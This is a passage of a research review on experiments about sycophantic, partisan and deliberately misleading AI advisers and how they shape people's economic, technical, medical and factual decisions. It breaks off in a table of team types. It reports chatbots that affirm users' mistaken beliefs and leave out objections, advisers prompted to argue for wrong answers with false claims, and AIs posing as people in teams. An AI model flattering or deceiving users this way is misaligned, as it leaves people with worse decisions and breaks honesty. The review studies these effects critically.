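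ChatGPT was probably less persuasive than the 1.20-point fall suggests. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who had just expressed at least moderate agreement with a misconception, and some of them would have answered less firmly the second time even without a conversation. This also makes the warning look less effective than it was. If 0.30 points of the fall would have happened anyway, ChatGPT's own effect was 0.90 points, and the warning reduced that by 0.34 points, or 38%.

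People who read the strongest warning wrote more than the others and argued harder. If longer replies indicate mental effort, as Hall and Hart assumed, these people put some of that effort into defending a mistake. The journal version of the study, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, also reports that the warning made people 0.20 standard deviations less willing to have an AI challenge their opinions again.

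DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants suspected bias because the researchers had warned them about it. Rathje and colleagues gave no such warning, but their disagreeable chatbots may have raised suspicion just by disagreeing. If that suspicion has the same effect, a chatbot loses some of its influence when it disagrees, but not all of it, since more than a fifth of DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants abandoned their misconception even after the strongest warning.

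### Partisan assistants and tasks with a standard

*Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* reports randomised trials in which 2,500 participants evaluated information with the help of GPT-4o variants that had different political leanings. Participants performed better with partisan assistants than with neutral ones, engaged more actively and showed less bias in their own evaluations. These benefits were larger when participants encountered views opposed to their own.

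The proposed explanation is automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it. A neutral assistant gives people little reason to check. An obviously slanted one may make them warier, and if its slant opposes their own, it may also raise objections they would not have thought of.

An invented example shows how a task of this kind can be scored even though a political opinion can't. Suppose someone judges ten headlines that flatter their own party (friendly) and ten that flatter the other (unfriendly), and five in each set are true. They believe eight friendly headlines, three of them false, and four unfriendly ones, all true. They have therefore judged 16 of the 20 correctly, and one measure of their bias is that they believe four more friendly headlines than unfriendly ones. An assistant that supports the other party then persuades them to reject two of the false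 friendly headlines and accept the remaining true unfriendly one. Their score rises to 19 and their bias falls to one headline, even if their opinion on gun control hasn't changed.

The results of the partisan trials and those of Rathje and colleagues can therefore both be correct. An adviser can make an opinion more extreme without making it less accurate, because the opinion has no correct value, and it can improve someone's judgement of evidence without changing what they want the government to do. The two sets of results are also consistent on disagreeable chatbots, which make people less certain. This helps when people are too sure of a false headline. It would be harmful if the chatbots talked them out of believing true ones just as often, but in the partisan trials the gains outweighed any such losses.

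An unprompted chatbot that leaves people's opinions unchanged looks safe when judged by extremity, but people did worse on the evaluation tasks with a neutral assistant than with a partisan one. That comparison didn't include people working alone, so it doesn't show how much either kind of assistant helps. The gain was also an average across partisan assistants, so it doesn't show that an assistant from the user's own side is useful, which is the case closest to sycophancy.

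Compared with their actual performance, participants underestimated how much the partisan assistants helped them and overestimated how much the neutral ones did. Their caution was still reasonable, since people can't know in advance that a biased source will help them. The researchers reduced the mismatch between perceived and actual help by giving people two assistants with biases on either side of their own view. A mildly conservative user, for instance, might have one assistant further to the right and another on the left. With such a pair, how much participants thought they had been helped matched their actual performance.

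An assistant's politics may matter less when its verdicts are correct. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots that labelled headlines correctly increased trust in true news and reduced trust in false news among both liberals and conservatives. However, people's trust in a false headline fell less when it suited their politics. In one of the studies, most participants who could choose their chatbot chose one close to their own politics, so a developer who wanted people to hear from assistants on both sides would probably have to supply the two together.

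## Thirty economic decisions, with and without AI advice

Conlon and Schwardmann, economists at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the choices of people who consulted an AI with those of people who decided alone. Most of the choices involved real money. The study measured choices rather than political opinions, which a chatbot can make more extreme without changing what a person does.

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults. Each participant made ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30, including investing, saving, estimating a tax bill and dividing money with a stranger. The researchers took the set from an earlier study by other economists, so they could not pick tasks that suited a particular result. In 24 of the 30 tasks, the choice could affect someone's pay, because the researchers selected one of each participant's decisions at random and carried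 it out.

### The dictator game from start to finish

In the dictator game, a participant has $3 and can send any part of it to another participant, a stranger. The researchers double whatever the participant sends, but there is a 10% chance that the stranger gets nothing. On average, the stranger therefore receives $2 × 0.9 = $1.80 for each dollar sent.

The participant answers two questions about these rules and then states an initial leaning, either "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount". They also say whether they would rather discuss this task or a later one with an AI. For 1% of participants, one of these answers takes effect.

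For each task, the participant is then randomly assigned to one of three conditions. In the control condition, they go straight to the decision. In the other two, they first talk to a chatbot. The baseline chatbot imitates ordinary ChatGPT, while the more sycophantic one has an extra instruction to help the participant feel confident about their leaning. Every participant does three or four tasks in each condition.

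The chatbot receives only what the participant writes. The participant starts with a ready-made message that describes the game and their leaning, and participants sent about 86% of these messages unedited. The conversation lasts between two and a half and four minutes, and replies are about two sentences long. The participant then sets a slider between $0 and $3.

After deciding, participants rate how certain they are that the best amount for them is within 10 cents of their choice, and how certain they are that it is on the same side of $1.50 as their choice. They also guess how many other people sent more than $1.50. If they talked to a chatbot, they rate how useful and enjoyable it was and say whether they want the same chatbot again.

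### How the chatbots slanted their arguments

To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 considerations across the 30 tasks. In the dictator game, for example, the doubling of the money is a reason to send more, and the risk of losing it is a reason to send less. The researchers used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to mark which considerations the chatbot had raised in each conversation. On a sample of 160 conversations, its labels matched those of human raters 79% of the time, while the human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time.

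Conlon and Schwardmann report that the baseline chatbot was 28.7 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it, and that the more sycophantic chatbot was 58.7 points more likely to do so. These figures are about twice the actual differences, based on their own coefficients. With the baseline chatbot, a reason for going "up" (such as sending more) appeared in 41.0% of conversations with people who leaned up and 26.9% of those with people who leaned down, a difference of 14.1 points. A reason for going "down" appeared in 24.5% and 39.1% of these conversations, respectively, a difference of 14.6 points. The reported 28.7 points is the sum of these two differences.

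Averaging over the two directions gives a plainer picture.

| How often the chatbot raised a given consideration | Baseline | More sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| If it supported the user's leaning | 40% | 45% |
| If it opposed the user's leaning | 26% | 15% |
| Difference (points) | 14 | 29 |

The correction doesn't affect the finding that both chatbots were slanted, one about twice as much as the other. But it shows that the extra instruction mainly made the more sycophantic chatbot leave out objections, though the chatbot also gave slightly more support than the baseline.

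### What happened to the choices

The researchers then asked whether talking to a chatbot pushed people with opposite leanings further apart. They estimated this equation:

Choice = α + β₀·Up + β₁·Chat·Up + β₂·Chat·Down + ε.

"Up" is 1 for someone who leaned up and 0 otherwise, "Down" is the reverse, and "Chat" is 1 for someone who talked to the chatbot. α is the average choice of people who leaned down and had no chat, and β₀ is the gap between the two camps without a chat. The effect of the chat is β₁ on people who leaned up and β₂ on people who leaned down, so the chat changes the gap by β₁ − β₂. ε covers all other differences between individuals. To combine dollars, percentages and hours, the researchers divided each choice by the standard deviation (SD) for that task in the control group.

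| Effect of the chat (SD) | Baseline | More sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| On people who leaned up (β₁) | −0.113 | −0.012 |
| On people who leaned down (β₂) | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| On the gap (β₁ − β₂) | −0.216 | −0.033 |

The baseline chatbot moved both camps towards each other. It narrowed the gap between them by 0.216 SD, about a fifth of the 1.028 SD gap without a chat. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of −0.285 to −0.147 for the change.

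The more sycophantic chatbot did not significantly change how polarised people's choices were. The interval for its effect runs from about −0.10 to +0.04, so any average polarising effect was probably small. But it depolarised choices much less than the baseline did (p < 0.001), so the sycophancy did influence people.

That average combines two models that behaved differently. The researchers randomly assigned each chat to either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2. With GPT-4o, the extra instruction changed the effect on the gap from −0.171 to −0.118. With GPT-5.2, it changed the effect from −0.261 to +0.054, though the latter is not reliably different from zero. Most of the harm from the instruction came from GPT-5.2, which had narrowed the gap more than GPT-4o without it. The instruction may have affected GPT-5.2 more because that model follows instructions more closely, in which case a developer's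 choice of prompt may matter more as models improve.

With the baseline chatbot, the gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of those the change was significant at the 10% level. It widened significantly in only one, a question about what to pay for coffee. With 30 tests at that level, one or two significant widenings are likely by chance.

Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that depolarisation occurs in both moral and non-moral tasks, but the evidence for moral tasks is weak. The gap in those tasks narrowed by 0.070 SD with a standard error of 0.073, which is compatible with no effect, though it also doesn't differ significantly from the 0.159 SD narrowing in other tasks. The weak evidence matters because moral tasks most resemble the personal conflicts in which Cheng and colleagues found harm.

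### Accuracy and certainty

A narrower gap is clearly an improvement only when both camps should be closer to the same answer. Seven of the tasks had a correct answer. In one, a computer picks a bag of marbles. The red bag is 60% red marbles and the blue bag 40%, and the blue bag was twice as likely to be picked. A marble drawn from the chosen bag is red. The probability that it came from the red bag is

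(1/3 × 0.6) / (1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.43.

Someone who leans towards the red bag has probably forgotten that the blue one was more likely from the start. A chatbot that mentions this moves them towards the right answer, even if it also tells them that their reasoning makes sense.

On these seven tasks, people's errors were 0.12 SD smaller after talking to the baseline chatbot than with no chat. The benefit of the more sycophantic chatbot is less certain. The estimate is 0.10 SD in a simple comparison but falls to 0.04 SD, which is not statistically significant, after adjusting for differences between people and tasks.

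The baseline chatbot also made people more certain of their choices, by 0.14 SD in tasks with a right answer and 0.12 SD in subjective tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann treat this as a sign that people found the advice informative, and even as an improvement in subjective decisions. Greater certainty is poor evidence of either, since in the models of sycophantic advice described earlier, certainty can rise without any gain in accuracy. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty in the subjective tasks by 0.19 SD, reliably more than the baseline did, so judging advice by certainty would favor the more sycophantic adviser.

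The more sycophantic chatbot also widened the gap between the two camps in how confident they were that the right choice lay in one direction or the other, by 0.12 SD. Their choices were about as far apart as with no AI, but each camp had become surer that it was right. The result for confidence is closer than the result for choices to what Rathje and colleagues found for political opinions.

### What experts had predicted

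Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to find out whether the main result was surprising. They described the experiment and asked what a chatbot like ChatGPT would do. Most (84.7%) correctly expected it to be sycophantic. When asked to assume that it was sycophantic, 82.3% predicted that it would polarise choices, and only 10.0% predicted depolarisation at least as large as in the experiment's actual result.

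The comparable estimate for these forecasts is −0.134 SD rather than −0.216 SD. Three of the tasks offered only two options, such as cooperating or defecting. Nearly everyone who leans towards cooperating does cooperate, so a conversation can make that group much less cooperative but only slightly more so. Some narrowing of the gap is therefore almost automatic. To avoid this, the survey asked experts to forecast people's certainty in those three tasks instead of their choices, and the researchers recalculated their result using certainty for those tasks too. After this change, the gap fell from 0.920 to 0.786 SD, or by about 15%. The recalculated estimate is arguably the better headline figure for the whole experiment because it reduces the influence of this automatic narrowing.

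The experts were wrong about this experiment, but the survey may exaggerate how wrong they were. It defined sycophancy partly as giving more supporting than opposing arguments, then asked the experts to assume the chatbot was sycophantic. That draws attention to the slant and away from anything else a chatbot might contribute. The 110 experts who also forecast individual tasks, with a chance of a $100 prize for accuracy, predicted an average widening of only 0.08 SD.

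### Why the gap narrowed

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the baseline chatbot's useful information outweighed its slant. Someone who leans towards giving generously has probably already thought of the reasons for generosity, so one overlooked reason to keep the money may sway them much more than hearing those reasons again. A chatbot can therefore offer mostly arguments that support people's leanings and still move them the other way on average.

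They also suggest that mild flattery may make people more willing to listen to an objection, and that people may discount a chatbot's praise as they discount an advertisement. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical paper, points to a limit on such discounting. In its model, an AI tilts its advice towards what a person would like to believe. People who understand this can filter out the predictable tilt, but they still learn less, because the AI's messages depend less on the facts.

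The smaller errors on objective tasks support the information account, as does the finding that the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on choices better than flattery or agreement did. People who had at first misunderstood the rules, and so had more to learn, also depolarised more (0.36 SD compared with 0.19), though that difference could be due to chance.

The results don't fit one alternative explanation, that people found the flattery suspicious and reacted against it, which psychologists call reactance. If they had, the more sycophantic chatbot should have depolarised choices more, but it did the opposite. One expert in ten had predicted such a backfire.

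Extra thinking time is harder to rule out. People in the control condition went straight to the decision, while the others spent about three minutes discussing it with a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the content of the chats affected choices, and that tasks with longer deliberation did not show more depolarisation. The effect of content shows that time isn't the whole explanation, but it could still be part of it. If three minutes of thought narrowed the gap by 0.10 SD whatever the chatbot said, the baseline chatbot's arguments would account for the other 0.116, and the more sycophantic chatbot's slant would have widened the gap by 0.067. Those figures would give exactly the published totals. Adding a group that spent three minutes writing about the decision without an AI would show how much of the effect comes from thinking time.

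Random error could also narrow the gap. If people who tend to choose high are already near the top of a scale, careless answers can only lower their average. But outside the three two-option tasks, most choices were well away from the ends of the scale, and the gap did not narrow significantly more for choices nearer an end. Confusion should also have made errors on the objective tasks larger, not smaller.

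The researchers do less to address the possibility that chatbots pull everyone towards the same moderate choice. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports that AI agents choosing on people's behalf favour popular options, which makes individuals' choices less distinctive. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that the models' attitudes to risk cluster near the human average. An adviser with these tendencies would move a cautious investor and a bold one towards similar choices, even if both had good reasons to differ.

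Two of the published transcripts fit this account. One participant, dividing $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, leaned towards keeping more in savings. The baseline chatbot suggested an 80/20 split, and the participant then put exactly $200 into the fund. Another leaned towards contributing little to a shared fund, received a suggestion of 40–50% as a middle ground, and gave $1.61 out of $3. These are only illustrations, and the more sycophantic chatbot also suggested even splits in some transcripts. The gain in accuracy is evidence against pure averaging, but it isn't decisive, because a correct answer such as 43% is near the middle of the scale. A better test would be whether people moved towards the particular amounts the chatbot named.

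### Other models, and what users wanted

The result may not apply to chatbots that are more slanted than the baseline one, so Conlon and Schwardmann sent the 60 ready-made opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them gave more considerations supporting the stated leaning than opposing it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the experiment's baseline, and none was as sycophantic as the more sycophantic version. Sycophancy had risen only slightly since 2024, and the trend was not statistically significant.

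This comparison used only each model's first reply, and sycophancy can grow as a conversation continues. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated user to pressure eight more recent models over five replies each. Of the sycophantic failures its judge model cited, 94% came after the first reply. But its scenarios were designed to provoke sycophancy, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seem to have pressed less hard. In their experiment, the baseline chatbot's slant was only slightly greater over whole conversations than in first replies.

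Whether newer models are less sycophantic also depends on how the user asks. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about choices such as what to name a cat. In five of six model families, older versions tended to agree more when the user stated a preference and added "right?" than when the user asked a neutral question, while newer ones agreed less. But when users said they had already settled on an option, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 percentage points across all models. Conlon and Schwardmann's opening messages were also plain statements of a leaning, so their test would probably miss any resistance newer models have learned to more obvious requests for approval.

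Participants in this experiment did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot, which matters because user demand could still lead companies to make chatbots more sycophantic. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the baseline on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a later task, although this difference is only marginally significant. These effects are tiny, but they make a strong preference for extra flattery unlikely. The choice of model mattered more, since participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than GPT-4o.

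By contrast, when Ibrahim and colleagues offered people a choice of sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs for advice on personal problems, most chose the sycophantic one. The two results are compatible because Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline AI was already agreeable, so their participants were rejecting only additional flattery. People deciding how many gallons of cola to produce may also care less about feeling understood than people who have fallen out with a sister.

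Participants also did not especially seek AI advice on decisions where it polarised choices. They wanted it more for complex tasks and tasks with a right answer, and less for moral ones. People who used AI at least weekly showed more depolarisation than less frequent users (0.26 SD compared with 0.10). This is reassuring about frequent users, though it may only mean that they take a chatbot's suggestions more seriously, including bad ones.

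### How far the result reaches

The participants had first seen each problem only minutes earlier. Their leanings predicted their choices well, but few people have a settled view on questions such as how to split 100 hours of training between two imaginary horses. A few facts can shift a leaning like that more easily than a belief someone has defended for years. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may do more harm when a decision involves a person's identity or ego.

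The experiment also required people to talk to the chatbot, and paid a bonus to those whose conversations were the most engaged and on-topic. A user at home can stop reading at the first sentence of approval. They can also keep chatting for an hour, which gives a sycophantic adviser many more chances to repeat itself than a four-minute chat does. Either kind of exchange might not have the same effect as the one in the experiment.

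One of the 30 tasks, about the value of a carbon offset, had misleading labels on its two leanings. Leaving out this task makes the depolarisation slightly larger, so the misleading labels don't explain the result.

A narrower gap in the 23 subjective tasks can't show whether anyone chose better, so Conlon and Schwardmann's conclusion that current AI advice tends to improve judgement has direct support in only seven tasks. For the other 23, it depends on the assumption that the same process was at work.

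### AI advice compared with human advice

Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with no advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also compared it with human advice. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the advisers.

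People who had talked to the AI rated their adviser as more rational and trustworthy than people who had talked to a human did, by well over a point on seven-point scales. Nobody chose between the two, so this preference appears only in the ratings. The AI was also more sycophantic, affirming what the participant planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. It wrote an average of 525 words to their 65, so people may have been rewarding effort as well as agreement.

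These differences did not appear in the donations. The averages were £25.8 with AI advice, £28.3 with human advice and £30.4 with none, and no two groups differed significantly. The groups also did not differ significantly in how confident they were in their decisions. But the study was too small to show that AI advice has no effect. The published test implies a 95% confidence interval from about £10 less with AI advice than with none to about £1 more, and a £10 fall would be a third of the average donation.

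An average can also stay the same when advice moves people in opposite directions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the baseline chatbot lowered choices by 0.113 SD among people who leaned toward a higher choice and raised them by 0.103 SD among those who leaned toward a lower one, so the average barely changed. Maier and colleagues did not ask the group without advice for an initial preference, so their experiment can't show whether advice brought generous and less generous people closer together.

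The researchers truthfully told participants who their adviser was, but only 64% of those with a human adviser believed that they had talked to a human. This also weakens the human comparison, although the result for donations was the same among those who believed it.

When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with users, when it suggested an amount, the average was £36.7, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.9. They attribute the change to the model accommodating the user's perspective. That may be good advice for someone who wants help with their own decision, but it also means that a model's answer to a direct question is a poor guide to what it will recommend once a user has explained what they want.

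## Problems with a right answer: misled novices and advisers who argue for errors

When a question has a right answer, a sycophantic adviser is more likely to leave the user's mistake in place, and an adversarial one is more likely to talk the user out of a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people made smaller errors on average on objective economic tasks after AI advice, but the average doesn't show how many mistakes the advice corrected and how many it introduced.

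Researchers can separate the two harms only by recording each person's answer before and after the advice. Suppose 100 people answer a question, 70 of them correctly, and then consult one of two advisers.

| Answer before and after | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 70 | 55 |
| Right, then wrong (error introduced) | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong, then right (error corrected) | 0 | 15 |
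| Wrong, then wrong (error preserved) | 30 | 15 |
| Right at the end | 70 | 70 |

A study that recorded only final answers would show no difference between these advisers, although B changed 30 answers and A changed none. Even the full table doesn't prove that A caused the 30 preserved errors, since those people might have kept their answers without any advice. Proving it would require a comparison with people who had a different adviser or none.

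### Novices who kept their mistakes

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, studied the errors that 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning left uncorrected. The students had to repair two short machine-learning programs, one to predict who has a high income and one to predict which wines are good. Each contained four planted errors. In the wine program, for example, one measurement was about a million times larger than another and needed rescaling.

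The students used a more sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. Both ran on GPT-4.1 and worked in two stages. One model, which had the solutions, read the student's message and listed the student's likely beliefs and misconceptions. A second model used that list to write the reply. In the more sycophantic version, the second model's prompt instructed it to affirm the student's beliefs even if they were flawed, to supply code that fitted them, and never to give corrections or hints. The less sycophantic version had no such instructions, and the list of misconceptions was enough to make it correct them.

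The less sycophantic chatbot therefore resembled a frank tutor with help from an answer key, rather than an adversarial adviser or a default assistant. As Bo and colleagues acknowledge, the gap between the two chatbots is probably wider than the gap between two commercial products. They also tested the chatbots on 80 questions that contained a misconception. A judge model rated the sycophantic chatbot more validating on 90% of them and the other chatbot more accurate on 68%. The two did not reliably differ on open-ended questions.

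Before using each chatbot, students inspected the code, wrote down what they thought was wrong and rated their belief in 12 statements from −100 to 100. They then worked with the chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes and rated the statements again. The researchers encouraged students to begin with their own hypotheses, because in pilot sessions the two chatbots had behaved similarly when people just asked what was wrong with the code. So the results apply to people who offer a diagnosis, and asking an open question may avoid much of the problem.

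To score the repairs, the researchers used F1, a measure that rewards a program for finding the cases it is looking for without raising false alarms:

improvement = (student's F1 − original F1) / (fully repaired F1 − original F1).

Students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the more sycophantic one. The published test implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 17 to 72 percentage points, so the effect is clear but its size is very uncertain. The 4.8% is not reliably different from zero. Scores with the more sycophantic chatbot varied so widely that some students must have made their program worse.

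The belief ratings suggest that the sycophantic chatbot mostly left students' errors in place. Students' mistaken beliefs improved with the less sycophantic chatbot but not reliably with the more sycophantic one, and neither chatbot reliably changed their confidence in beliefs that were already correct. The number of correct beliefs did not reliably differ either, so correction helped mainly by changing how strongly students held their beliefs. Students who often used chatbots seemed less affected by the sycophancy, but this result is borderline.

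Students asked mistaken questions at similar rates with both chatbots and were similarly willing to follow the advice. But over-reliance, which here meant making wrong changes to the code on the chatbot's recommendation, took up 47.4% of their work with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the other. One of the two people who classified this behaviour had also designed the experiment, which could have biased these percentages, but the F1 scores don't depend on anyone's judgement.

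### How one error survived

One student, labelled P5, asked the more sycophantic chatbot about a problem that the wine program didn't have. The chatbot confirmed the diagnosis and wrote code to deal with it, which P5 took as a sign of being on the right track. When the code wouldn't run, P5 spent several more exchanges trying to fix it with the chatbot, without success. Even if the code had worked, it would have been irrelevant to the planted errors. Afterwards P5 said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

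Bo and colleagues don't say what P5's diagnosis was, but one of the likely mistakes they list for this program shows how damaging such help could be. A student might believe that the program has learned its training examples too closely and needs a tighter restraint. The restraint was already too tight, so a chatbot that helped the student tighten it would have made the program worse.

People can also persist in an error despite good advice. Another student, P23, believed that the income program couldn't have learned its examples too closely because it used only six kinds of information. The less sycophantic chatbot corrected this directly. P23 ignored the correction and, still convinced that the chatbot was wrong, later gave it a low rating for reliability.

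Most students didn't notice the sycophancy. When interviewers asked them to compare the chatbots, 12 of the 24 saw no difference, five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and seven described a difference related to sycophancy. One of those seven was P5, so noticing the sycophancy afterwards doesn't mean a student resisted it at the time. Some students blamed themselves, including one who thought the poor result came from asking uninformed questions.

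The students' ratings of the two chatbots for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not reliably differ. But they felt that the less sycophantic one had offered more alternatives and that their program had improved more with it. They used each chatbot for only about 15 minutes, and longer use might have made the pattern easier to see.

### Advisers told to argue for an answer

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which advisers could introduce new errors as well as preserve existing ones. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than an exact model of the Earth shrunk to the same size. They rated their confidence, discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and answered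 those five again. The researchers instructed the AI adviser to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, using false claims if necessary.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A "helpful" adviser argued for the right answer all four times, a "mixed" one twice and an "unhelpful" one never. Each adviser agreed with the participant's original answer in two conversations and opposed it in the other two. The unhelpful adviser therefore supported two of the participant's wrong answers and argued against two right ones. In the fifth conversation, the main test, the adviser always opposed the participant.

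In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of those with a helpful adviser adopted its answer, compared with 80% for the mixed adviser and 61% for the unhelpful one. Students with the unhelpful adviser had already seen it get four answers wrong. Students had felt especially unsure about the questions used in the fifth conversation, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

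The students' accuracy on this last question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it, but their confidence rose from 21% to 76%, on a scale where 0 means a pure guess. Accuracy didn't improve because the adviser was right in only about half of these conversations and students didn't resist its false arguments more than its true ones.

When students received feedback, their trust in the unhelpful and mixed advisers fell with experience. In the conversations where the adviser disagreed with them, the share who adopted the unhelpful adviser's answer fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. For the mixed adviser it fell from 77% to 54%, and for the helpful one it rose from 80% to 95%. The 128 students in a second experiment received no feedback. Their trust did not change consistently over the conversations, and in the last conversation the helpful, mixed and unhelpful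 advisers persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of students.

### Talking people out of a correct answer

The third experiment is the clearest test of whether an adviser can introduce errors. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. For the last conversation, they chose the question each student had been most confident about among those the student had answered correctly. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so every student it persuaded gave up a correct answer. Some students saw only a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons.

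| Share who gave up a correct answer | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times was at least as persuasive as one that had been right four times (they misled 48% and 38% of students, a difference that could be chance). Feedback protected students from the unreliable adviser but seems to have made them more vulnerable to the reliable one, which misled 67% of them with feedback and 38% without. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. The rise from 38% to 67% suggests that a confirmed record of good advice can also increase trust, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

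The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. All 263 decision-makers received feedback, and the advisers were either helpful or mixed. Overall, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. A good record helped the AI, which persuaded 90% of people in the last conversation if it had been helpful and 55% if it had been mixed. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, which don't reliably differ. They often knew little about the question, and they made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the correct answer, compared with 4.8% for the AI.

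More persuasive advice did not mean more accurate decisions. About half the decision-makers began the last conversation with the right answer. The AI persuaded 78% of people when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood, while human advisers persuaded 65% and 33%. Final accuracy was therefore roughly

AI adviser: 0.5 × 78% + 0.5 × (100% − 63%) ≈ 58%

Human adviser: 0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × (100% − 33%) = 66%.

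The AI corrected more errors but introduced nearly twice as many. The eight-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance with groups of this size, but there is no sign that the more persuasive adviser helped people more.

Across the four experiments, true arguments from an AI had an advantage only with people who were already confident. At 50% confidence, the AI was about one percentage point more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood. At 90% confidence, the difference was about 17 points. Confidence is a poor safeguard, though, because 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert were no harder to persuade, but people who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

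When the AI's opening message contained flattery, its odds of persuading the person were about 2.5 times as high. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so flattery may not be the cause.

These experiments don't measure how often ordinary chatbots mislead people. The researchers chose questions people find difficult, and participants working alone answered about half of them correctly, no better than guessing. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. The AI also had permission to deceive, which commercial assistants normally don't have.

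### Doctors' answers before and after advice

Doctors usually know more about their cases than these students knew about physics or machine learning. The medical experiments below didn't use advisers built to agree with doctors or oppose them, but some recorded doctors' answers before and after AI advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer multiple-choice questions, look at an AI's answer with its cited sources, and answer again, for a total of 736 decisions.

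| | Right after advice | Wrong after advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before advice** | 498 | 23 |
| **Wrong before advice** | 110 | 105 |

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the published figures, 61 of the 105 preserved errors occurred when the physician didn't adopt the AI's right answer. The AI was wrong in the other 44. Of the 23 introduced errors, 17 followed wrong advice, and in the other six the physician abandoned a right answer that the AI had also given. Physicians therefore left more errors in place by rejecting good advice than they introduced by accepting bad advice. No group answered twice without advice, so second thoughts may account for some of the changes.

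The AI's wrong advice did more harm when physicians thought a cited source supported it. They gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 such cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support.

Experience reduces this danger but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

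People may also be unable to tell whether advice has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Students whose accuracy hadn't changed rated the AI as less influential than either of these groups did.

A medical AI adviser can become sycophantic without being told to agree, because it is given the doctor's opinion first. Its agreement is then weak evidence that the doctor is right. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders, with either the clinician or the AI answering first, using 70 clinicians and a customised GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician answered first,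 but only 3% of the time when the AI did.

The second opinions were still useful on balance. After seeing them, clinicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these decisions than those who saw it second. Consulting the AI first keeps its opinion independent of the clinician's, but the clinician may then anchor on its mistakes. This order also leaves no unaided answer to compare with the final one, so researchers can't count the errors the AI introduced.

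## Teams of three with a hidden supportive or contrarian AI

An adviser that contradicts people can mislead or annoy them, and in a team it can also make them reluctant to share what they know. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, with 905 people in 572 three-member teams. Many of the teams included one or two AIs that posed as people and either encouraged the others or contradicted them. Contrarian AIs made people feel less safe in their team, but in the one task with a right answer, people who had worked with one contrarian AI improved the most. Both results depend on the task more than the paper's summary suggests.

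### Six kinds of team and three tasks

The researchers recruited participants online in August and September 2025 and assigned them at random to six kinds of team.

| Team | Participants |
|---|---|
| Three people | 278 |
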